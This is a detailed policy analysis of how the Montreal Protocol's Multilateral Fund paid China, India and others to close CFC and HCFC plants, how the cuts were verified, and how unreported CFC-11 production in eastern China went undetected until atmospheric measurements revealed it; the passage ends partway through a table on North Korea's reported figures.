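Manufacturers make CFC-11 by reacting carbon tetrachloride with hydrogen fluoride. Each tonne of CFC-11 needs at least 1.12 tonnes of carbon tetrachloride, however efficient the process. A plant that starts the year with 200 tonnes of carbon tetrachloride, buys 3,000 and ends with 100 has used 3,100 tonnes, enough for about 2,770 tonnes of CFC-11. If the plant's log shows only 2,000 tonnes of CFC-11, which would need about 2,240 tonnes of carbon tetrachloride, the manager has to explain the other 860. All plants lose some material, but a loss of more than a quarter would be hard to believe.

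Verifiers can also check a plant's reported production against its stocks. The opening stock plus the year's production, minus sales, should equal what is in the tanks at the end of the year. If the plant had 300 tonnes in stock, made 2,000 and sold 2,050, the verifier should find 250. Verifiers can then compare sales invoices and export papers with the customers' records. For HCFC plants, UNEP instructs auditors to build each plant's history from its production, storage and sales records, usually for three to five years, and compare it with national sales, imports and exports.

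These comparisons matter most at "swing plants", which can make either CFC-11 and CFC-12 or HCFC-22 on the same equipment. A visitor to a running plant cannot easily tell what it made last month. Its purchases are better evidence, because the two CFCs are made from carbon tetrachloride and HCFC-22 is made from chloroform. China's project later extended to carbon tetrachloride production, which gave the government a reason to track the raw material from the supplier's end too.

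The Multilateral Fund now has a standard format for verifying that production has ended. These methods all start from a list of known plants, and a manager who buys raw materials for cash and keeps hidden books can defeat several of them at once. They also require someone to check every year for as long as the plant can still run.

Dismantling reduces the burden of inspection, because an inspector can confirm in one visit that workers have cut up a reactor but must keep returning to check an idle one. This makes dismantling a good milestone for the final payment, after which the payer has no leverage. The requirement is harder to apply to a swing plant, whose owner can reasonably want to keep the reactor to make HCFC-22, and it does not prevent displacement.

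### China's closure in 2007

China banned CFC production from 1 July 2007 and ordered companies to demolish the equipment by 15 August, as Reuters' *China moves to outlaw CFCs* (2007) reported. The ban exempted CFCs for medical sprays, for use as raw materials in making other chemicals, and for some other uses. The World Bank counts six plants that closed on that date. According to a United Nations statement from the time, which the Brazilian environmental group Pick-upau reposted, five plants closed and production would fall from a peak of 55,000 tonnes in 1998 to about 550 tonnes a year, all for inhalers.

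China's 99 per cent fall from the peak went well beyond the 85 per cent cut the treaty required by 2007. The World Bank lists an "accelerated phase-out" of CFCs and halons among the plans it added to the project, so the Fund was also paying for the faster phase-out, on top of the 1999 money. The early closure is evidence that a government will move faster under a further agreement, but it is weaker evidence on whether the original terms would have produced anything better than compliance on time.

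In February 2015 the World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group reviewed the whole project, including halons and the other chemicals. It rated the outcome "highly satisfactory", the quality of monitoring "substantial" and the risk to the results "negligible to low". The group is part of the Bank but reports to its board instead of its management. Its risk rating looked much less reliable after scientists detected new emissions of CFC-11.

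The World Bank calls the project cost-effective. The US$150 million for ending CFC production comes to about US$2.70 per kilogram of annual output at the 1998 peak. That figure excludes the money for speeding up the closures and the separate grants to companies that used CFCs, so the full cost per kilogram was higher.

It is harder to tell how much of the closure the payments caused. China's use of ozone-depleting substances grew by more than 12 per cent a year from 1986 to 1997, when it reached 87,600 tonnes. Ten more years of growth at 12 per cent would have taken it to about 272,000 tonnes. The Bank says that in this period the alternatives could not yet compete and making the old chemicals was becoming more profitable, so the industry would probably not have shrunk by itself.

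But other factors also contributed to the closures. The treaty's deadline applied with or without this agreement, and Kelly (2004), in *The Multilateral Fund for the Implementation of the Montreal Protocol*, notes that the treaty was among the first environmental treaties to use trade sanctions, which an exporting country had good reason to avoid. Chemical companies could also move into HCFCs, whose markets were growing as CFCs disappeared. It seems most plausible that the treaty made closure necessary, while the HCFC market made it easier for companies to bear and the money helped the government impose it on them early. If that is right, the same US$150 million would probably have bought much less without the treaty.

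### India's agreement

India's producers accounted for 16 per cent of world CFC production in 1998, according to the business news site Trellis. The grant's beneficiaries were SRF, Navin Fluorine Industries, Gujarat Fluorochemicals and Chemplast. With so few companies, the government had less need of an elaborate auction, but a lopsided negotiation was a greater concern because a single company that refused to cooperate could cause India to exceed its national ceiling.

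The deal was India's first for a whole industry. According to a statement reported in edie's *India gets $82 million to help get rid of CFCs*, it gave India overall control of how it reached the limits and more freedom in spending the money, along with new duties to manage the programme. According to one Down To Earth article, the companies were expected to use the money to develop alternatives to CFCs, while the other described the grant simply as compensation. The difference matters little in an agreement that pays by results, because the Fund was buying lower production, and a company that had delivered it could spend the money on research, redundancies or dividends.

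India also closed early. Garima writes that it completely ended CFC production and consumption on 1 August 2008, almost 17 months ahead of schedule. According to the Multilateral Fund, the Executive Committee set up a group in 2008 to discuss an accelerated end to India's production, and UNEP later referred to accelerated phase-out agreements with both China and India. The two largest producers therefore both went back to the Committee to renegotiate their final years. A long agreement makes this possible because, by its final years, each side knows how the other behaves and the remaining production is small enough to bargain over.

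### Reopening the agreements for inhalers

The closures created a problem for people with asthma whose inhalers still relied on very pure CFCs. In 2009 the parties to the Protocol asked the Committee to consider letting China and India make these CFCs. In April 2010 the Committee changed both production agreements to allow production of pharmaceutical-grade CFCs for export, initially for that year and subject to annual review.

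A plant that makes CFC pure enough for medicine also produces some that is less pure but would still work in a refrigerator. An exemption for medicine could therefore have become a source of ordinary CFCs. The Committee required the producing country to minimize this output and pay to destroy it, and the World Bank had to verify that the producer had access to an approved method of destruction.

UNEP sets out the records that the exporting country had to collect:

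- orders and invoices from the inhaler makers
- approvals from the governments of both the importing and the producing country
- the raw materials used in the production run
- the amounts of pharmaceutical-grade and other CFCs produced
- transport, storage and disposal papers for the material destroyed
- the producer's export documents
- audit reports covering all of these

The list is a strong check because its figures have to agree. Suppose inhaler makers order 500 tonnes and a plant makes 620, of which 120 fail the purity test. The raw materials used must match 620 tonnes of production, the disposal papers must show 120 tonnes, and the orders, invoices and export documents must show 500. The Fund's secretariat also asked the importing country how much had arrived. A manager who wanted to divert 50 tonnes would need false papers from a disposal company, or a foreign government willing to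 confirm more than it had received.

This check was much tighter than the one in a standard consumption agreement, where the verifier sees only one country's records. It was practical because the trade was small and every buyer was known. The Committee also said it would consider using the penalty clause for any production the audits found excessive, so the threat of a financial penalty remained after the ordinary plants closed.

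### China's HCFC plants

By 2013 China made 92 per cent of the HCFCs that developing countries produced. In April that year the Committee agreed to pay China to end this production as well, by 2030. UNEP's *UN to Support China to Phase out Ozone-Depleting Substances* (2013) gives the maximum payment as US$380 million, and ACHR News' *Agreement Will Eliminate China’s Production of HCFCs* (2013) as US$385 million. The first stage, worth US$95 million over four years, covered the treaty's first two steps, ending with the 10 per cent cut by 2015. The World Bank's *China Receives US$95 Million Grant to End Production of Ozone-Depleting Global-Warming Gases* (2013) gives that cut as 47,000 tonnes.

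About a quarter of China's money was for the first tenth of its reduction. Payments were roughly US$2,000 per tonne in the first stage and would be at most about US$690 per tonne over the rest of the agreement. But three-quarters of the total was still to be paid after 2015, when China had most of its cuts left to make. By contrast, no payments remained under Iran's HCFC agreement by the time its last limit took effect.

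HCFC-22 raised a problem that CFCs had not, because plants could earn carbon credits under the Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism for destroying HFC-23, a by-product of making it. In 2010 the Committee asked whether these credits gave plants a reason to make more HCFC-22 than customers wanted. Overproduction in the baseline years of 2009 and 2010 would raise China's later ceilings and could also strengthen a plant's claim for compensation. The Committee told auditors to compare each plant's production in the three years before it joined the scheme with production in the three years after.

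The 2013 agreement also required China to retire capacity that it was not using. Paying to retire idle equipment keeps the remaining plants from replacing the output of those that close. Suppose ten plants can each make 10,000 tonnes a year but make only 7,000, for a total of 70,000 tonnes. If the Fund pays three of them to close, the other seven can still make 70,000 tonnes by running at full capacity. Quotas can prohibit this increase, but removing the spare equipment makes it physically impossible.

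The other large gap was feedstock, meaning chemicals that a factory turns completely into something else, such as the HCFC-22 used to make non-stick plastics. The Protocol does not limit these. The Committee's 2010 audit instructions had described moving plants from refrigerant to feedstock as a "win-win situation", because the company could keep operating and the HCFC would not reach the air. The agreement three years later instead required China to close and dismantle production for controlled uses and to ensure that plants that received money did not switch to feedstock. This stricter rule makes verification easier, because a plant that legally makes feedstock can sell the same gas as refrigerant, and the verifier then has to follow every tonne to the customer.

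UNEP mentions that, besides the usual verification before each payment, the Fund would deduct from later payments any interest China earned on its grants. The account rules in the 1997 grant agreement do not cover interest. If US$20 million sat in a bank for a year at 4 per cent, the deduction would be US$800,000, which would reduce the incentive to collect money early and spend it late.

The World Bank's *China HCFC Phaseout Project Stage II* (2018) records that China met its 2015 commitment on HCFC consumption. Consumption excludes exports, and other developing countries were using nearly half of what China made, so meeting that commitment does not prove that production had fallen as promised. *China cuts massive amount of ozone-depleting substances* (Hou, 2025) reports that, according to the Chinese environment ministry, the country had phased out 628,000 tonnes of these substances by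 the end of 2024 and expected to eliminate another 90,000 in 2025. Those totals cover every chemical since the phase-out began, and they come from the government whose performance the tranches are meant to test.

HFC-23 is still a problem at the plants that remain. In 2013 EIA's *China deal will prevent 8bn tonnes of greenhouse gases* warned that the agreement would be a "hollow victory" unless China stopped factories from venting the gas, including factories that made HCFCs only for feedstock. China reported HFC-23 emissions of 937.8 tonnes for 2024, equivalent to 13.88 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, according to EIA (2025). Argentina, India and Mexico also reported generating the gas that year but declared no emissions. EIA doubts those declarations because studies have found that even plants with the best available controls release some.

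## Unreported CFC-11 production after the closures were verified

Once China and India had closed their CFC plants, countries reported almost no production of CFC-11. But emissions of the gas began to rise after about 2012. In *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (May 2018), Montzka, Dutton and colleagues concluded that someone was probably making it again without reporting it. The paper appeared almost eleven years after China's plants shut down.

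### Estimating emissions from the air

CFC-11 has no natural source and survives in the air for decades, so extra emissions anywhere eventually raise the concentration worldwide. NOAA, the US agency for the oceans and the atmosphere, samples the gas at sites far from any factory. Scientists estimate each year's emissions by comparing how much CFC-11 the atmosphere would have lost without new emissions with how much it actually lost.

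Sunlight in the stratosphere slowly breaks down CFC-11, and Montzka and colleagues assumed that the gas lasts 57.5 years on average. If the atmosphere holds 5.5 million tonnes, about 96,000 tonnes should break down in a year. If the total falls by only 46,000 tonnes, emissions that year must have been 50,000 tonnes. If it falls by 26,000, they must have been 70,000. A wrong lifetime would shift both estimates by about the same amount, so the method measures a change in emissions more reliably than their level.

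The real figures were close to these. The atmospheric concentration of CFC-11 fell by 2.1 parts per trillion a year from 2002 to 2012, but by only 1.0 a year between mid-2015 and mid-2017. The team estimated that emissions averaged 54,000 tonnes a year in the earlier period and 67,000 in 2014–2016, a rise of 13,000 ± 5,000 tonnes (one standard deviation), or about 25 per cent.

This calculation assumes that air moves in and out of the stratosphere at a steady rate. If less CFC-11 had reached the stratosphere after 2012, less would have broken down, and the concentration would have fallen more slowly even without new emissions. The team tested this possibility in two three-dimensional models of the atmosphere, using recorded weather. Changes in circulation could account for up to half of the apparent rise, which would leave about 6,500 tonnes unexplained.

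The difference in CFC-11 concentration between the hemispheres supported this result. Most emissions come from the north and take time to mix across the equator, so northern air always holds slightly more CFC-11, and the gap widens when emissions grow. The gap widened by half after 2012, but it did not widen in simulations with constant emissions.

Neither leaks from existing products nor accidental production was likely to explain the rise in emissions. In 2008 existing products, mostly insulating foam, still held about 1.42 million tonnes of CFC-11, which leaks out slowly. Emissions of 54,000 tonnes were 3.8 per cent of that stock. By 2015 leakage would have reduced the stock to about a million tonnes, so more than 6 per cent would have had to escape each year to produce emissions of 67,000 tonnes. Demolishing old buildings can speed up the leaks, but this should have happened first in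 the rich countries that used most of the CFC-11 in the 1970s, and US emissions fell between 2008 and 2014. HCFC-22 plants can also make CFC-11 by accident, but the team expected the amounts to be small and the plants to capture most of it.

The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel agreed that unreported production was the most likely explanation. It did not determine who was responsible, according to the environmental news site Dialogue Earth.

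### Tracing part of the rise to eastern China

Some evidence about the location came from NOAA's observatory on Mauna Loa, in Hawaii, which receives polluted air from eastern Asia in autumn. Since 2009, autumn samples rich in HCFC-22 had also been rich in dichloromethane, an industrial chemical that the same region emits. After 2012 they were rich in CFC-11 too. This pointed to a new source in eastern Asia, but the observatory is too far away to map the source or measure its size.

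*Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) used measurements from two closer stations, Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. The CFC-11 concentration at a station jumps above its background level when the wind blows from an area that emits the gas. The researchers used weather data to simulate how plumes would travel from different places to the stations, then worked out which pattern of emissions best explained the measured jumps. They estimated that emissions from eastern China in 2014–2017 were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher than before the rise, they wrote in Dialogue Earth, and the increase came mainly from Shandong, Hebei and the surrounding provinces.

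Increased emissions from eastern mainland China explained at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise in CFC-11 emissions. The two monitoring stations used for this estimate detect emissions mainly from that region, where about 35 per cent of mainland China's people live. The rest of the increase could have come from elsewhere in China or from other countries that no station covers.

The method also locates where the gas escapes, which may not be where it was made. If a workshop sells a drum of CFC-11 to a foam maker in another province, most of the early emissions will come from the foam maker. Emissions of two related gases were better evidence of production. Emissions of carbon tetrachloride, the raw material for CFC-11, and of CFC-12, which the same equipment can make, were also higher than expected in eastern China after 2013. Foam makers using old stocks of CFC-11 would not have caused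 those emissions.

### Why the Fund's checks missed it

The Fund's verifiers had compared the purchases, production logs and stocks of the plants that China declared. Undeclared workshops were not on the list, so the national total did not include their output.

The Committee took the same approach in North Korea, where it agreed, after a technical audit of the industry, to compensate the country for closing its plants (UNEP, 2002). It was to pay in phases, once verifiers had confirmed that production had stopped permanently and workers had dismantled the equipment. Such verification is strong evidence that the audited plants have closed, but it cannot rule out a new one.

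The check on national consumption could also miss unreported production. Suppose a hidden workshop makes 5,000 tonnes of CFC-11 and sells it all to foam makers in the same country. Official production, imports and exports are all zero, so official consumption is also zero. No shipment crosses a border, so customs officers have nothing to stop, and a verifier who compares licences with customs entries finds no discrepancy.

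Undeclared use of CFC-11 could improve a country's recorded performance under its HCFC agreement. If a foam maker secretly replaced 100 tonnes of HCFC-141b with 100 tonnes of CFC-11, the country's recorded consumption would fall by 11 ODP tonnes while its true consumption rose by 89, because CFC-11 is about nine times as damaging to the ozone layer. China's first HCFC agreement was paying for conversions in the foam industry during the same years in which CFC-11 emissions rose. The agreement provided for inspections of a sample of converted lines, which could detect such substitution only at the factories sampled.

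Ordinary factory inspections were a weak safeguard. According to an EIA investigation described in SpaceDaily's *China to beef up CFC inspections as UN investigates illegal emissions*, foam factories in China were rarely inspected, and owners and managers said it was easy to hide the evidence when inspectors came.

When the World Bank's evaluators gave the project a reassuring risk rating in 2015, CFC-11 emissions had been rising for about two years. Records from the closed plants would not have alerted them to the rise.

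### The missing carbon tetrachloride

The Executive Committee had seen a warning about carbon tetrachloride, the raw material for CFC-11, years earlier. In 2009 its secretariat compared industry information on the chemical with the figures that governments report under the treaty. The two differed by around 40,000 tonnes, or more than 20 per cent of world production, according to UNEP. The Committee asked the secretariat to report the discrepancy to the Protocol's scientific and technical panels, neither of which could inspect factories.

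The 40,000-tonne gap in the 2009 carbon tetrachloride accounts was enough to make at most about 35,700 tonnes of CFC-11. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2021), in *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019*, later estimated that unreported production averaged between 25,000 and 100,000 tonnes a year from 2013 to 2018. The lower figure would require at least 28,000 tonnes of carbon tetrachloride a year, so a gap as large as the one in 2009 could have concealed production at that rate.

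The Committee discussed the missing tonnes about four years before emissions rose, and poor record-keeping or unreported legal uses could also have caused the difference, so the missing tonnes are not evidence of illegal CFC-11. But they showed that the raw material accounts were too imprecise to reveal a large diversion. A payer would have had a better chance of noticing one if it had required governments and industry to reconcile those accounts before it paid later tranches.

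Carbon tetrachloride is also convenient to monitor. Only 16 companies in China produced it, as an unavoidable by-product of making other chlorinated chemicals. A government can keep inspectors at 16 sites, but not at every foam factory.

### EIA's investigation and China's inspections

EIA's undercover investigators approached companies that might be buying CFC-11, and in July 2018 it published evidence from 18 of them, in ten provinces. All 18 confirmed that they used CFC-11 to make insulating foam, and according to EIA, laboratory tests later found it in foam samples. EIA told the parties that the companies used CFC-11 mainly because it was cheap and made good foam. It calculated that foam making could account for a significant part of the extra emissions, but accepted that there might be other sources.

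China investigated 19 foam companies in response. According to a letter from its embassy in Britain to the Guardian, it had found no CFCs at 12, had detected CFC-11 at one and was still investigating the other six. The letter, which EIA's *Illegal CFC-11 production* discusses, also reported two illegal producers.

A wider inspection campaign found little more. China reported in UNEP's *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system* (2019) that it had inspected 1,172 companies between August and October 2018. Inspectors tested products from 394 foam makers and "system houses", which mix the ingredients for foam. They punished six companies for using CFC-11 and fined them 1.4 million yuan in total. In the summer of 2019 they tested products from another 322 companies and sent samples from 37 of them to laboratories for a second test.

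These results are hard to compare with EIA's. EIA counted the companies that admitted using CFC-11, which does not give a rate for the industry. The inspectors arrived after the story had become international news, when any foam maker with CFC-11 in stock had good reason to get rid of it.

China also reported raids on three production sites:

| Site | Where the equipment was | What inspectors found |
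|---|---|---|
| Dandong, Liaoning (July 2018) | Behind a seafood-processing workshop | 145 tonnes of carbon tetrachloride, two sets of equipment, no production records |
| Mengzhou, Henan (July 2018) | In an idle building of a machining company | 32.6 tonnes of carbon tetrachloride, 29.9 tonnes of CFC-11, one set of equipment |
| Bo'ai, Henan (May 2019) | In an idle workshop of a resin maker | About 70 tonnes of carbon tetrachloride, 13 tonnes of CFC-11, two sets of equipment |

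The CFC-11 at these sites, plus all that the raw material could have made, comes to about 264 tonnes, less than 4 per cent of one year's extra emissions from eastern China. Seizures understate what a site can produce, because a workshop that used up and replaced such stocks every month would make far more over a year. Even so, Montzka and colleagues noted in 2021 that the inspections had uncovered only small amounts compared with the measured rise. Either inspectors missed most of the producers, or most producers had stopped before inspectors arrived.

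The new controls on carbon tetrachloride look more useful than the raids. From June 2019 the environment ministry kept supervisors every day, in two-week rounds, at all 16 companies that made the chemical as a by-product. They checked how much each company made, stored, converted and sold. The ministry also required automatic monitoring of production. Seven companies had installed it by the end of September, and the rest were to have it by the end of the year. Ten makers of HCFC-22 offered informers rewards of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan. The top reward was more than twice what the average offender in the 2018 campaign had paid in fines.

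EIA welcomed the action but warned that closing a few companies without wider changes could let similar ones appear in other regions. According to HVAC&R News' *Has China halted illegal production of CFC-11?*, the ministry disputed the 2019 finding about eastern China but agreed to set up a monitoring network and raise penalties for illegal producers. China maintained in its report to the parties that October that it had fully met its obligations under the Protocol.

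### The fall in emissions by 2019

Emissions were falling quickly by then. The 2021 estimates correct for changes in air circulation.

| Period | World emissions (tonnes a year) | Eastern China (tonnes a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56,000 | 7,200 |
| 2014–2018 (2014–2017 for eastern China) | 69,000 | About 15,000 |
| 2019 | 52,000 | 5,000 |

Global CFC-11 emissions fell by 18,000 ± 6,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019. A second measuring network, with its own stations and instruments, recorded the same change in concentrations. At Mauna Loa, the autumn correlation between CFC-11 and other pollutants had disappeared by 2019, although the wind was still bringing air from eastern Asia. Montzka and colleagues attributed 60 ± 30 per cent of the fall to eastern China and thought that other regions had also contributed. Emissions fell before the pandemic slowed economic activity in early 2020,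 so the pandemic cannot have caused the drop.

The team thought stronger enforcement after 2017, in China and elsewhere, probably caused the decline. But emissions of carbon tetrachloride and CFC-12 from eastern China had started to fall one to two years before those of CFC-11, so production there was probably shrinking in 2017 and 2018, partly before the first reported raids. The publicity and the raids may have hastened a decline that had already begun.

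The fall did not undo the damage, because foam traps much of the CFC-11 used to make it and releases it over decades. By the start of 2020, unreported production had added between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes to the world's stock. Emissions in 2019 were still 2,000 to 24,000 tonnes above what the team expected without the illegal production. Leaks from new foam or a few remaining producers could explain some of that excess.

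### The Fund's limited hold over money already paid

The payments for closing China's CFC plants had ended long before 2018, so the Committee had no tranche left to withhold or reduce. The repayment rule did not cover missed targets.

China had other money to lose, because almost US$290 million of its grant for closing HCFC plants was due after 2015. But the usual conditions for an HCFC tranche concern HCFCs, so a country could meet all of them while someone there made CFC-11.

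When the parties discussed the emissions in 2018, they told the Protocol's secretariat to consult the Fund about how to respond to illegal production. Climate Home News noted in *China faces pressure over illegal greenhouse gas production* that this could lead to financial penalties or to extra support for countries struggling to comply. According to SpaceWar, the parties had been unwilling earlier that year to take punitive action until EIA's findings were independently verified. China's 2019 account lists fines on foam makers and criminal cases against producers, but no repayment to the Fund, cut in China's grants or new condition on a tranche.

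A penalty would have been difficult to calculate in any case. The Fund's formula uses excess production or consumption, whereas the stations measure emissions. Production could have been two to four times the extra emissions, so the 7,000 tonnes emitted from eastern China might correspond to production of 14,000 to 28,000 tonnes a year. China could have contested any penalty based on that range, and the ministry was already disputing the emissions estimate.

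The tranches paid for real closures. All three hidden sites were on the premises of other kinds of businesses, and China reported no restart at the plants that the Fund had paid to close. The mistake was treating verified closures as proof that national production had ended. The setback was modest globally. Emissions had fallen from a peak of about 350,000 tonnes a year in the late 1980s to 54,000, and the later rise reversed about 4 per cent of that fall.

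The instalments were also not to blame for the illegal production. Foam makers bought CFC-11 because it was cheap and worked well, and they would have had the same reason to buy it under a treaty ban without payments. The recovery is weak evidence that the contract worked, though, because scientists outside the Fund found the problem, and China acted after the money for its CFC plants had run out. The delay would have mattered even if payments had continued. About five years passed between the start of the rise and the 2018 paper, and a country on yearly tranches could have collected five payments in that time.

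### HFC-23 and the search for more stations

The parties are now trying to explain a similar mismatch for HFC-23, a by-product of HCFC-22 production. In November 2025 they asked two expert panels to further analyze the difference between reported emissions and those that scientists estimate from atmospheric measurements. UNEP's *Decisions adopted by the Thirty-Seventh Meeting of the Parties* (2025) also invites countries with HCFC-22 plants to explain voluntarily how they estimate their emissions, if they have not already done so.

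With HFC-23, the error could come from known plants. Suppose a plant generates 500 tonnes in a year and its owner reports that an incinerator destroys 99 per cent of it, so declared emissions are 5 tonnes. If the incinerator breaks down for five weeks while the plant keeps running and venting the gas, true emissions are about 53 tonnes. An inspector could discover this by comparing the incinerator's operating log with the plant's production log. If the emissions come from undeclared HCFC-22 plants, that inspection would find nothing, and the parties would again have to look for hidden producers.

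More measuring stations would help tell these cases apart. Megumi Seki, head of the Ozone Secretariat, told the 2025 meeting that closing the gap in atmospheric monitoring would be a vital step, according to UNEP's *Report of the Thirty-Seventh Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (2025). In decision XXXVII/1, the parties asked the secretariat to continue assessing possible sites and prepare for monitoring there, with a budget of US$100,000 for 2026. They also asked the Executive Committee to take the estimated costs into account when it considers a "funding window" for pilot projects. In a separate decision, they asked the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel to include a limited number of such pilots as a scenario in its estimate for the 2027–2029 budget.

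The decision relies on countries to volunteer, which could limit the value of the new stations as an independent check. China could not have moved or switched off the instruments at Gosan and Hateruma, because they are in South Korea and Japan. But a government can refuse to host a station, and one that runs its own network also controls the data. China planned to start building its own network in 2021 and to begin measuring in 2022.

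Measurements from even a well-placed station would be too imprecise to test an ordinary tranche condition. The 2019 estimate for eastern China has an uncertainty of plus or minus 1,000 tonnes. If Iran had used only HCFC-22, its 2013 limit would have allowed about 6,900 tonnes, and a 10 per cent cut would have been about 690 tonnes, well within an uncertainty of that size. Emissions also lag behind consumption, because refrigerant can stay in a machine for years before it leaks. A station can therefore reveal unreported production of thousands of tonnes a year, but the Committee still needs customs and production records to tell whether a country is a few per cent over its limit.

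## Penalties imposed, tranches delayed and payments blocked

When the records show that a country has exceeded its limit, the Executive Committee can hold back the next tranche or cut the grant permanently. It made permanent cuts in two cases in spring 2009 and in a third in April 2010. Late payments have been far more common, and many began with a request that never reached the Committee.

### The penalties of 2009 and 2010

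UNEP's 2009 report to the parties covers the first two penalties in one sentence, which cites decisions 57/28 and 57/30 and gives "non-compliance" as the reason. The sentence does not name the countries or say how far they exceeded their limits, how much money they lost or how the Committee calculated the penalties. UNEP's 2010 report is just as brief about the third case, decision 60/35. An official elsewhere who read these reports to judge how seriously to take the clause would learn only that the Committee sometimes used it.

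No HCFC limit applied before 2013, so all three penalties must have come from agreements on CFCs or other older chemicals. Governments report each year's consumption by 30 September of the following year, so in spring 2009 the latest figures the Committee could count on were for 2007. The CFC limit fell that year from 50 to 15 per cent of the baseline. A country with a baseline of 200 ODP tonnes could consume 100 in 2006 but only 30 in 2007. If it imported 45 tonnes in 2007, it would have exceeded the limit by 15 tonnes even after cutting its consumption by more than half. A breach like this may well have led to the 2009 penalties, although an older one would also fit the dates.

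The Committee did not treat the clause as automatic. During the same period it set up one small negotiating group on penalties and another on the link between the work done and the release of tranches.

The penalties also came late in the CFC agreements. CFC consumption had to end by January 2010, so if the third case concerned CFCs, the Committee punished a breach after the last reduction was due. The penalty could still discourage the country from going back to CFCs and warn others, but the warning would work better if they knew how large the penalty was.

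Neither the later dispute over the clause in the second-stage HCFC template nor the response to China's illegal CFC-11 suggests that the Committee became keener on penalties.

### About half the requests came on time

Around the time of these penalties, the Committee counted how many of the tranche requests due at each meeting had arrived on time.

| Meeting | Requests due | On time | Share on time |
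|---|---|---|---|
| 57th (March–April 2009) | 90 | 58 | 64% |
| 58th (July 2009) | 73 | 23 | 32% |
| 59th (November 2009) | 70 | 44 | 63% |
| 60th (April 2010) | 55 | 25 | 45% |
| 61st (July 2010) | 32 | 18 | 56% |
| Total | 320 | 168 | 53% |

The total probably counts some tranches more than once, because a request that missed one meeting could be counted again at the next. If every late request was counted again, the 320 entries would represent only 182 separate tranches. Either way, countries and agencies missed a deadline 152 times in five meetings, while the Committee imposed three penalties.

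A late request is different from a withheld tranche, since the Committee cannot refuse a tranche that no agency has requested. But the two can have the same cause. An agency that knows a country has spent only 10 per cent of its last tranche has little reason to submit a request that will fail the 20 per cent test. It will wait, and the conditions will have delayed the money without any decision by the Committee. A request may also be late because a ministry has lost its ozone officer, a supplier has gone bankrupt or the agency is slow. The published counts do not separate these cases, so they cannot show how often the conditions themselves delayed the money.

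Some of the delay clearly had practical causes. The Committee noted in 2010 that, for the second year running, countries were behind schedule in preparing their HCFC plans. After the earthquake in Haiti that year, the Committee sent the ozone office there an extra US$20,000 and asked UNEP for a plan to restore the work to its earlier level.

The agencies' performance also varied. For 2009, the Committee scored UNIDO 92 out of 100 against its business plan and the World Bank 71. These scores cover much more than tranche requests. When an agency does delay a tranche, the country still has to wait for its money.

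The Committee responded to late requests by writing to the countries and agencies concerned. It was also lenient about the last CFC tranches. By April 2010 the CFC limit was zero, but some governments still had not requested the final payments under their CFC plans. The Committee gave them until July and asked them to consider using the money to keep CFC consumption at zero and prepare for the HCFC phase-out. Any tranche not requested in time for the July meeting would become part of the country's HCFC plan.

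Suppose a small country had US$80,000 left in its CFC plan. If it applied in time, it could spend the money on customs training that would also help with HCFCs. If it missed the deadline, it could ask for the money again under the next plan. The rule protected countries with weak administrations from losing money over paperwork, but it also meant they lost little by missing the deadline.

Delays were still accumulating in 2015, and the requests to merge late tranches came from countries with major delays in their HCFC plans, according to the Multilateral Fund.

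More recent figures on data reporting may explain why requests still run late. A tranche depends on consumption data, and the parties encourage governments to report by 30 June to help the Fund's work. For 2024, only 74 of 198 parties did so, according to UNEP. The number reached 170 by the binding deadline of 30 September and 194 by the end of October. A country that reports in September cannot use that year's figure to support a request at a mid-year meeting.

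### The treaty's own procedure for missed limits

A country that exceeds its treaty limit also faces a procedure outside the Fund's control. The Ozone Secretariat compares each country's reported figures with its limits and reports any excess to the Implementation Committee. This group of parties reviews compliance and is separate from the Fund's Executive Committee. It asks the government to explain the excess and usually to submit a plan of action with yearly limits. It then drafts a decision for the annual Meeting of the Parties.

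The parties choose from a list of measures. Item A is help, such as money or technical advice, item B is a formal caution, and item C is the suspension of rights under the treaty, including the right to trade in the chemical concerned. A country that follows its plan of action keeps its good standing even while its consumption exceeds the normal limit.

The procedure can give a country years to return to compliance. In 2015 the parties noted Libya's plan to return to its HCFC limits by 2022, enforce its import licences and ban the purchase of air conditioners that contain HCFCs. In 2025 they closed the case after finding that Libya had kept its commitments.

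This procedure can conflict with the Fund's contracts. If a country exceeds a limit set in both the treaty and its multi-year agreement, it loses the right under the agreement to receive its next tranche on schedule. Under item A, however, the parties may decide that it should continue to receive help to return to compliance. The Executive Committee can satisfy both by paying for training or the ozone office while it withholds the tranche, or by agreeing to a new payment schedule. But the contract is a weaker deterrent if a government expects help after a breach.

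The treaty procedure is also much more public. Its decisions name the country and give its limit and reported consumption, often to a hundredth of a tonne, whereas the Fund's reports on its three penalties give none of this. An official who worries about embarrassment abroad may find the treaty procedure more serious than a penalty from the Fund, even when the country loses no money.

### North Korea: when compliance may not bring payment

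North Korea has been through nearly every stage of both systems. In July 2010 the Executive Committee deferred projects that UNEP and UNIDO had proposed for the country. According to UNEP, communication with the national ozone office was inadequate, and continual problems with how money reached the country made it uncertain whether projects there could last. The first HCFC limit was more than two years away, so the deferral cannot have been a response to missing it.

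North Korea then missed that limit. It consumed 90.6 ODP tonnes of HCFCs in 2013, roughly 16 per cent more than the baseline of about 78 that its later limits imply. The plan of action that followed, which the Ozone Secretariat reproduces, allowed it 80 tonnes in 2014 and 70.16 tonnes a year from 2015 to 2017. After that, it had to return to the treaty's normal limits.

North Korea exceeded its limits again in 2019, and in 2020 the parties noted a second plan. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXII/6* made further assistance "subject to the application of relevant United Nations Security Council resolutions". The Security Council's sanctions over the country's nuclear weapons and missiles restrict transfers of money and equipment. North Korea could therefore meet all of the Fund's conditions and still not be paid.

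That possibility weakens the incentive in any agreement. Suppose a tranche is worth US$500,000 and the required cuts would cost the government US$200,000 in enforcement and lost trade. If payment is certain, the government gains US$300,000 by complying. If it thinks it has only a one-in-ten chance of being paid, the tranche is worth US$50,000 to it, and complying would leave it US$150,000 worse off on average. The payer cannot fix this by verifying the cuts more carefully, because the government doubts that it will be paid even if it makes them.

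North Korea's reported figures exceeded the second plan's limits in three years.

| Year | Production limit (ODP tonnes) | Reported production | Consumption limit (ODP tonnes) | Reported consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 24.80 | 24.81 | 58.00 | 58.03 |
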